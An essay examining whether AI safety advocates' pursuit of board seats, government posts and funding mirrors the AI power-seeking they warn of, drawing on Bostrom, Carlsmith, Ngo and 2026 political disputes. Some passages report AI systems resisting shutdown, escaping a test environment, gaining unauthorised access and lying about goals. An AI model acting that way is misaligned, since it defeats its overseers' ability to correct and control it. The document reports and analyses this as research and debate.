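# Whether AI Safety Advocates' Pursuit of Influence Mirrors the Power-Seeking They Warn Against

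## AI power-seeking and the routes by which safety advocates gain influence

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI through research, policy, funding or posts in companies and government. Many of them warn that a capable enough AI system would try to gain power over humans, because power helps with almost any goal. Critics reply that the advocates have also sought power, in the form of board seats, government posts and control over research money, and for the same reason. This criticism is harder to dismiss than an ordinary complaint about lobbying because it rests on the advocates' own theory.

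Power, in this debate, means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against the resistance of others.

### Why an AI system might seek power

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, gives the example of a driver who wants to reach another city and first has to put fuel in the car.

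*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI system with a harmless final goal can still be harmful. Almost whatever its purpose, a sufficiently advanced system will tend to protect itself from harm, protect its goals from alteration, and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

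The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he proposed that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a system whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to get more computers and to stop anyone who might switch it off, even though its goal has nothing to do with people.

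Such a system needs no ambition or desire to command. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason, noting that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. They do it because not doing it would interfere with other things they want. His thesis covers intelligent agents of any sort, and he checked it against human behavior. He observed that people usually gather far more resources than they need to live on, often for status or comfort and less commonly for altruistic ends. Because the thesis is this general, critics can apply it to the people who make the argument. But Bostrom wrote that an agent may find more resources not worth the effort if it has no easy way of acquiring them or competes with others about as strong as itself. His most alarming conclusions concern a superintelligence with no serious rival.

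In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI trader that loses money because it misjudged a share price does not count, since its objectives are fine. Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour in which a system actively tries to gain or keep power.

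Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply both town A and town B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and perhaps very harmful to town B, but the harm is limited to that. If the same system hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers who came to take it off the grid, it would be seeking power, and Carlsmith thinks it would be much more dangerous.

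He suspects that a system with flawed objectives will by default also seek power if it can plan and understands its strategic situation, because it can see that power would help. He suggests that one way to think of power is as the number of options an agent has. He treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. In 2021 he estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, in a way that amounts to an existential catastrophe. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

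Two details of his account affect any comparison with people. He notes in passing that systems with perfectly good objectives also have reasons to seek power, though those objectives can mark some ways of getting it as acceptable and others as not. His definition also depends on what the designers intended, and a social movement has no obvious designer.

Experiments have produced small-scale versions of power-seeking. Carlsmith describes one in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek. The agents learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding. 80,000 Hours describes later cases, including a test in which OpenAI's model o3 tried to sabotage its own shutdown, sometimes even when explicitly told to allow it. 80,000 Hours calls these incidents relatively minor. Other researchers have formalised the convergence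 thesis mathematically, but their results hold only under stated assumptions.

### The advocates and their opponents

Much of AI safety's money and many of its people come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement initially focused on causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that AI has since become a major concern for part of the movement, particularly "longtermists", who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be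 a top priority. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

Effective altruism (EA) and AI safety overlap heavily but not completely. Many effective altruists still work on other causes. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other prominent figures signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and many of them had no connection with EA. Critics who write of "the movement" as though it had a single set of aims and a single source of funding are simplifying, though less so about the funding than about the aims.

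Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and they oppose most rules justified on grounds of catastrophic risk. The Trump administration adopted much of their argument in September 2026, after several industry leaders had called for a slower pace. Officials attacked effective altruism by name. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, placed EA-linked groups in what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which in his view pushes for rules that would handicap the United States against its competitors. Forlini reports that the administration also resists regulation because a slowdown could hurt a stock market buoyed by AI shares. Some researchers who study AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, distrust safety advocates too, but for different reasons.

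### Board seats, government posts and money

The standard example of a board seat is Holden Karnofsky's at OpenAI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member.

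Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, more than from the money itself. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI roughly once a week and advocate for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

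Part of Open Philanthropy's case for so large a sum resembles Bostrom's argument about convergent instrumental goals. Open Philanthropy said that it found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, and that working closely with OpenAI would leave it better placed to react to a wide variety of situations than any single line of research would. It added that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. A position that is useful in many possible futures is almost by definition a convergent instrumental goal. The same is true of ordinary savings, so the resemblance alone does not show that anything was wrong.

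The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, estimated that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI's real gain was an endorsement from people known for worrying about AI. On his reading, each organization gained influence from the grant, and it is not obvious which gained more. Karnofsky's single seat gave him a voice and a vote on the board but fell well short of control. Few outsiders thought much about the board's powers until it briefly removed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023.

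For government posts, the main example is a fellowship that began in 2022. Open Philanthropy advertised for people to train in policy and help find fully funded places in executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, with a focus on AI and biotechnology. The first 15 fellows started that summer. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created, then took over the programme. Since 1970, American law has allowed such arrangements, in which a non-profit pays the salary of someone who works in Congress or a federal agency.

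By October 2023, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), each of the three chief lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job notice from early 2026, more than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements since 2022, and 35 more would follow that year. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reports that many fellows are offered full-time jobs by their host offices or elsewhere in government.

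How much influence this brings is debatable. Fellows advise and help with drafting, but they do not vote, and their host offices direct their work. Horizon denies that it pursues policy goals or screens applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and did not require a particular worldview.

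Congress is also short of expertise. According to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...*, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI as late as October 2026. Other organizations fill the same gap without attracting much suspicion. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, for example, announces 15 technologists placed in the House and Senate for 2026. Placing experts in congressional offices is common, so if Horizon differs, the difference lies in who founded it and what that founder wants from AI policy.

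Funding extends influence further than seats or fellowships do. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, ahead of its launch in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. In the spring of 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, for work on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's founding director. Horizon was also placing fellows at both institutions. Critics call this a network because the same donor and the same people keep turning up. RAND and CSET both told Politico that their funders have no say in their conclusions.

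That may well be true, but the donor can still have a good deal of influence. By choosing which grants to make, a funder this large affects which questions researchers can afford to study and who can make a career of studying them, even if it never instructs anyone. The pattern extends to organisations that scrutinise AI companies, and some of the money for that scrutiny depends on the industry's success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a non-profit that had investigated an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies.

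Some safety-minded people helped found the companies that build advanced AI, among them OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Founders, unlike donors or congressional fellows, decide what to build and when to release it. Dario Amodei, Karnofsky's former housemate, left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, and his sister Daniela is its president. Scribner notes that neither has identified as an effective altruist, though *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and by October 2023 an Open Philanthropy officer, Luke Muehlhauser, held one of the four seats on its board. Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested to make AI safer, the same reason he gives to charity, and that any returns would go back into philanthropy.

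### Conduct, reasons and danger

People who argue about the comparison often fail to separate three questions, which are whether advocates act like a power-seeking AI system, whether they have similar reasons, and whether they pose a similar danger.

A good deal of public evidence shows that safety advocates sought money, seats and posts, and got them. Carlsmith's list of what a power-seeking AI system might do includes getting access to financial resources and gaining unauthorised channels of influence, so the comparison is partly right. But the list also includes hacking, making backup copies of itself, lying to humans about its goals and resisting shutdown, and a grant that the donor explains on its own website has little in common with those. Other episodes may come closer, but a critic who wants to make the full comparison has to identify which items on the list have a human counterpart.

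One person may take a job in Washington to help prevent a catastrophe and another because it is a good job, and most people probably have mixed motives that they could not sort out themselves. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the OpenAI grant were instrumental, but the motives of a hundred or so fellows are unknown. Some writers within the safety community therefore prefer the term "structural power-seeking", which means a tendency to act in ways that significantly increase one's power, whatever the motive.

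Even if safety advocates and AI systems sought power in the same ways and for the same reasons, the danger could differ. Carlsmith's scenario ends with almost all of humanity permanently disempowered by systems that nobody can correct, whereas a senator can send a fellow home and a think tank can look for another donor. But even with good intentions and ordinary methods, a few advocates could end up in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. How dangerous that would be depends mostly on whether anyone else could still overrule or remove them.

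## The charge from accelerationists and other outside critics

Critics outside the safety movement mostly agree that it has gained influence, but disagree about how that influence would turn into control and who would hold it. Marc Andreessen expects large AI companies to win, Shyam Sankar expects a self-appointed elite, and Peter Thiel fears a world government. Venkatesh Rao sees the danger in the movement's confidence in its own reasoning. Few of them rely on instrumental convergence, and Andreessen denies that AI systems could seek power at all, so each version of the charge needs its own evidence.

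### Regulatory capture

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks AI regulation will end in regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows a story that economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers wanted one because it would give them the market. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens human survival, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of government-approved companies from start-ups and open-source software.

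This can happen even if no Baptist wants power. The reformers make the moral case, legislators respond to it, and companies with good lawyers shape the details. Compliance costs that a large company can easily afford can then keep a small one out of the market. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, and says it left the biggest banks much bigger. But some of that growth came before the act, when large banks bought failing rivals in 2008.

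He also argues that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. This goes too far. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of its links and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. By the same test, readers would also have to discount Andreessen's own arguments, because his firm invests in AI start-ups.

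Andreessen believes a power-seeking AI could not exist, so he does not accuse the advocates of acting like one. In his view, evolution prepared animals and people to fight for survival, whereas AI is code that people own and control, with no goals of its own. If he is right, power-seeking is a human trait, and the people who ask for control over AI deserve more suspicion than the AI does. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) discusses his alternative, which is to leave AI's future to the free market.

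The behaviour of AI companies since then fits the capture theory only in part. Anthropic, which has asked for regulation, could pass for a bootlegger. OpenAI, an incumbent, is harder to place. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman as $25 million donors to Leading the Future, a political network that campaigns against much AI regulation on the ground that it entrenches incumbents. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also questioned the motives of some safety groups, which called such allegations intimidation. A company counting on the advocates to win it a cartel would have little reason to attack them. Legislators can also spare small companies, as California did in its 2025 law on frontier AI, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million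 in annual revenue.

Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, rejects the idea that companies invented the danger for profit. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Alexander also points to a record of a 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei had no job in technology.

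This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. But it does little to answer Andreessen's main argument, since he had already granted that the Baptists believe what they say. His claim is about who benefits from the rules, and a sincere chief executive can benefit from them as much as a cynical one. Settling who benefits would require examining the content of a particular rule and what happens to competition after it takes effect.

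David Sacks makes a different version of the charge. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he argued that effective altruist donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with "propaganda money". In his account, this distrust leads to regulation, which slows American companies in their race with China. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. She estimates that together they have given more than $1 billion to efforts against existential risk from AI.

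The shared funding is well documented. Compact's *misanthropic altruism* puts the 2025 spending of six EA-aligned grant-makers at $1.25 billion, although such grant-makers also support causes such as global health and animal welfare. The claim that the funded groups coordinate is an inference. Roytburg notes that the organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map, from university labs to blogs, use similar language without necessarily acting together, but Weiss-Blatt thinks they still amount to a top-down movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people's worries about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the donors talk about. If the donors did try to buy public opinion, they seem to have failed to move it towards their own concerns.

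As evidence that the money changed minds, Sacks cites a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 gives the same two figures, with Canada at 40 per cent and the Netherlands at 36. Far fewer safety groups work in Canada and the Netherlands than in the United States, so American donors are unlikely to explain the gap between American and Chinese opinion.

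Critics on the left argue that rich people captured the movement, whereas Sacks thinks the movement captured politics. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) presents the placement of Horizon fellows as a way to get policies that favour Silicon Valley. It quotes Politico's finding that at least two of the fellows attended a Senate forum on AI that was closed to journalists and the public. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they already wanted to build. Both sides accept the same facts about donors and placements but disagree about whom the network serves, so those facts cannot show which account is right.

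### How the charge became a government position

The events that led the Trump administration to adopt this criticism began in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,200 of its experimental agents had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A week later, employees of the leading American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI development. More than 1,100 people signed it.

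On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes his work there and earlier at OpenAI as pretraining research, the part of development that makes large models capable. Coxon, who likely gave up millions of dollars in equity, posted that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post passed 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Several Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed Coxon, and within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed finding ways to pace development.

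Trump rejected the warning outright, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 14 September that AI would not take over the world and that the whole thing was a hoax. Scribner reports that he also compared it on social media with "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. An official Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, a Defense Department under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as accusing effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military into submission. Sacks warned that a government-coordinated slowdown would lead to regulatory capture.

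About a week later, a memo began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser outside the White House staff wrote it. The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei among the people who built the EA network. The memo lists Amodei's family ties to the movement, through his sister Daniela and her husband, Karnofsky, under the label "the Anthropic knot".

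Only some of these officials' claims concern whether the advocates seek power. Trump's "hoax" claim is about whether the danger exists, and the Pentagon's slogan is about loyalty to the country. Hegseth did accuse people of seeking control over the military, and Sacks accused people of seeking control over the AI market. The family and funding ties in the memo are real, but they go back to when OpenAI was a small non-profit, and they do not show that anyone planned the alarm of 2026.

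Justin Wang tried to supply that evidence in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), published in the *Stanford Review*, a student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded. He alleges a "premeditated effort" to use the July incident, the open letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. He starts from the letter's statement that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support, then follows the careers of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler. Hedley has had an account on the main EA discussion forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. He also advises a forecasting institute funded mostly by Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving. Adler donated to a political committee funded largely by Anthropic through another group. Wang links Encode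 to EA through its published donor list.

All of this could be accurate without proving his conclusion. Some of the links are weak. Wang mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley's time at Longview. He also counts Adler's work for the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to EA, though that institute exists to promote technological progress.

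Alexander, a writer on the other side, provides better evidence for long preparation by quoting the *New Yorker*'s account of how Amodei hired Hedley at OpenAI in 2017. In an early presentation there, Hedley suggested that the company might avert an arms race by building a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. So one of the people behind the 2026 letter had wanted something like it for nine years. But many political campaigners hold an aim for years and act when they get an opportunity, and this opportunity came from an accident in OpenAI's own testing.

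Lichtenberg has a simpler explanation for the reaction to Coxon. American opinion turned against data centres between February and September 2026, and by September 64 per cent of respondents in one poll opposed building them quickly. People already angry with the industry were ready to listen. He also draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people come to find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can happen without an organiser and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. This explanation weakens the claim of coordination, but it also means the size of the alarm is not evidence that Coxon was right.

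### The vanguard

On 14 September *The Free Press* published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* by Shyam Sankar (2026), the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US military. The essay compares the advocates with Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into humanity's future and a right to make others comply. Sankar traces this attitude to EA's moral theory. He argues that effective altruists rank all needs on a single scale and ask why one country, one species or the present generation should come first. He thinks the institutions they fund agree on nothing about the future except that ordinary Americans should not control it.

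Someone who believes that a wrong decision about AI would kill everyone may well see a majority vote for that decision as a mistake to get around. Lenin reasoned similarly in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), arguing that workers left to themselves would demand only better wages and conditions, so a party of professional revolutionaries had to lead them. Sankar describes a real temptation for anyone who claims to foresee a disaster that most people cannot.

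No one disputes that the institutions overlap and share donors. Sankar infers from a moral theory that the advocates claim a right to force compliance, but their methods do not support this well. Lenin's party seized power by force and in January 1918 shut down an elected assembly in which it lacked a majority. *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, asked an elected government to act, and the president refused. The advocates' concern is also no longer confined to a small group. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll, taken after the administration had begun its attacks, in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

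Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticizes a narrower group, the outside experts who test AI models for dangerous abilities. The foundation describes them as a partisan class that claims to be neutral and uses government ties, industry allies and media pressure to become overseers of the technology. It compares them with the specialists in online disinformation who, in its view, built a censorship industry in the same way. Its main example is METR, a non-profit evaluator that works with Anthropic and RAND.

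The foundation notes that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, which is weak evidence about how well METR tests AI systems. It has a better point in calling METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator, because when a company can choose who inspects it, the public has reason to ask how independent the inspector is. But the problem there would be the company having too much power over the evaluator, while the foundation mainly worries that the evaluator has too much power over the company.

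### Emergency as a road to world government

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, is less concerned with who the advocates are than with how fear affects everyone else. He explained his view in four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, which the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian* reported from recordings. He drew on the Christian prophecy of a ruler who gains power over the world by promising peace and safety. In his modern version, constant talk of catastrophe from nuclear weapons, climate change or AI frightens people into accepting a world government that can stop dangerous science. He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI takeover, as examples of the type.

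In this account, tyranny can arise without anyone planning it, because people can spread the fear in good faith and whoever later runs the institutions it created can misuse them. Thiel does not dismiss the dangers. He told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in 2025 that people's default answer to existential risk is world government, which he thinks could be as bad as the risk.

The secular part of the argument has some support. Governments often gain powers in an emergency and are slow to give them up. Some thinkers close to the movement have also considered very strong measures. Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some future technology made mass destruction easy, civilisation might survive only with far more intensive policing and effective global governance, though he stopped short of recommending them. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective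 Altruism Comes for AI* applies a libertarian version of Thiel's worry to current politics, accusing the movement's "doomsayers" of lobbying for new agencies with alarming powers.

The speculative part of the charge is the step from fear to world government. The alarm of September 2026 was about as favourable a moment for that step as anyone could have expected, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. But Trump quickly dismissed an international slowdown. One episode cannot refute a prediction about the long run, but it does show that fear among the public and several chief executives is not enough when a powerful government objects.

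### A critic who grants good intentions

For almost twenty years, Venkatesh Rao has blogged alongside the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with EA, and he counts many of its insiders as friends. In the subtitle of his essay *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) jokes that EA promises to solve AI safety and "now we have two problems". He grants that the insiders are people of integrity and that their stated aims are mostly good, but he thinks the movement's power is growing in "somewhat alarming ways" and that others need to check and balance it.

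Rao's target is wider than EA itself. It is an "EA formation" that spans philanthropy, rationalism, research on existential risk, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. The formation has no membership list, and Rao counts a person as part of it if its ideas and methods have shaped how they think and act. This definition avoids the objection that the Amodeis and others do not call themselves effective altruists. Its drawback is that a group with no boundary is hard to hold to account, and almost anyone's success in AI policy could count as the formation's influence.

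Rao hypothesizes that the danger comes from a style of thought. He describes the formation's moral reasoning as abstract, formal and short of contact with experience, and says it comes with an unusually strong demand to act on the results. He argues that its members are good at expressing doubt within a model, for example by saying they are 60 per cent confident rather than 80, but much worse at doubting the model itself, including what it counts as valuable and who is entitled to set the priorities. When people from another moral tradition see something that the members' framework cannot represent, the members tend to call for better analysis. Rao thinks they should instead accept that their method has limits.

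Of the outside critics, Rao comes closest to the advocates' own theory. Like him, AI researchers worry about a system that pursues a flawed objective with great ability and cannot question it. In both accounts, the problem can arise without malice, and more competence can make it worse.

The growth in influence that worries Rao is easy to confirm, but his claim about how effective altruists think is harder to test, and there is some evidence against it. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two of the movement's founders, wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with the philosopher Krister Bykvist, a book on how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. Rao could answer that a scheme for weighing moral theories by their probability is one more model, and that its users will trust it too much. That is a fair reply, but it makes his claim difficult to refute, because he could treat any doubt that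 effective altruists write down as part of another model.

Rao's remedy of checks and balances partly avoids the problem, because it makes sense for any group with this much influence, whether or not he is right about the group's psychology. Duncan, a software engineer who is much more hostile to the rationalists, makes a similar demand. He recounts a history of abusive experiments and sympathy for autocracy in parts of that community, and asks who will check the people from it who now want the public's trust on AI.

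### The critics' own money and power

The main reply to the outside critics is that many of them also have power and money at stake. Tyler Johnston makes this argument in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), which appeared in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, itself an AI advocacy group. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had been around for some time and spiked just after Coxon resigned.

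Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives who work for them. The accounts included those of Andreessen Horowitz, the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Some of the busiest critics had no known connection to the industry, and a few were on the left.

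He concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to put their message about AI risk before the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he argues that the accusation fits the accusers just as well. His method has the same weakness as Wang's. People with similar interests will respond to the same news in the same week whether or not anyone organises them, so a map of connected accounts cannot show that someone ran a campaign.

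Later reporting came closer to showing one. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to share articles, most favourable to the industry and some attacking "AI doomers". The evidence is a chain of tracking links through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company that pays creators by results. Few of the posts disclosed sponsorship. One that did named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz. Urban Legend declined to comment, and most of the paying clients remain unidentified.

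The critics' financial interests are easier to establish. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to Gage. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of Innovation Council Action's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. Craft said it has no involvement in the group and that its employees may serve on such boards in a personal capacity. Sacks also chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, which puts him closer to government power than any Horizon fellow.

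However, safety advocates cannot claim to be the poorer side. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that pro-safety political committees had become a major source of election money by October, while Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

The reply therefore rebuts anyone who treats shared donors and well-placed friends as proof of a plot, since the same evidence would implicate Andreessen and Sacks, but it doesn't clear the advocates of the charge. If power is useful for almost any goal, people who want faster AI have as much reason to seek it as people who want safer AI. But only the advocates have based their case on the danger of capable agents that seek power.

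## The charge from within the safety community

Richard Ngo is harder to dismiss as an interested party than Andreessen or Sacks, though his critics have tried to. He is an alignment researcher who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, and he thinks the alignment problem is real and extremely important. In July 2024, while still at OpenAI, he wrote on two forums popular with safety advocates that their community was seeking power, that the rest of the world would resist, and that the contest would get harder. His criticism had gone much further by 2026.

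### Structural power-seeking

Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", a term that applies regardless of motive. He says it doesn't imply that anyone is selfish or power-hungry, or even that the strategies are mistaken, since doing the right thing for the right reasons often involves gathering some power. He leaves motive out because outsiders have no good way to check it, and because sincere people often do the same things as self-interested ones.

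This definition is broad enough to cover nearly everybody. Ngo admits that no one can get anything done without some structural power-seeking, and one reader complained that the term would cover going to a networking event. Ngo's charge is also much weaker than Carlsmith's charge against dangerous AI systems, which depends on a flaw in the system's objectives. Its force comes from Ngo's comparison with other advocacy groups, since he thinks AI safety does more structural power-seeking than most of them.

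He gives six examples. Safety advocates try to raise a lot of money, to gain influence inside governments and companies, and to control how AI systems get their values. They favour people who worry about AI risk when they give out jobs and grants. They try to prevent the release of some research and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. They also recruit students, some of them still in high school. Open Philanthropy's grants and the Horizon fellowships are clear examples of the first two, and much of the list would also describe a church or a trade union. Withholding weights is different because it gives the advocates nothing new to use, but leaves everyone else with less and makes the few companies that hold the weights relatively stronger.

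Ngo gives three reasons why this movement would seek power more than others do. The first is that its members are unusually consequentialist: they judge actions by their results. Someone who starts from the result they want and works backwards will soon arrive at power as a means, whereas someone who thinks mainly about duties or character may find the idea distasteful. This is close to Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, applied to people instead of machines. The second reason is urgency, since many advocates expect the rest of the world to act too late and think that someone needs a central plan. The third is that the movement has concentrated on elites with similar motivations, partly because it is young, the risk is abstract and its founders set that pattern. Ngo later said he would add the speed of the movement's growth.

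These are reasons to expect more power-seeking, but none of them measures it. A reader asked whether Ngo was really sure that the Sierra Club, the Mont Pelerin Society or the Fabian Society sought power less. The examples were well chosen. The Fabians, for instance, set out in the 1880s to bring socialism to Britain by getting their members and ideas into existing institutions, which is a clear example of structural power-seeking. Ngo answered that he had said "most" groups, not all, that nobody could be certain about such things, and that movements differ in too many ways for a simple ranking. His answer is fair, but the comparison still rests on one well-placed person's impression.

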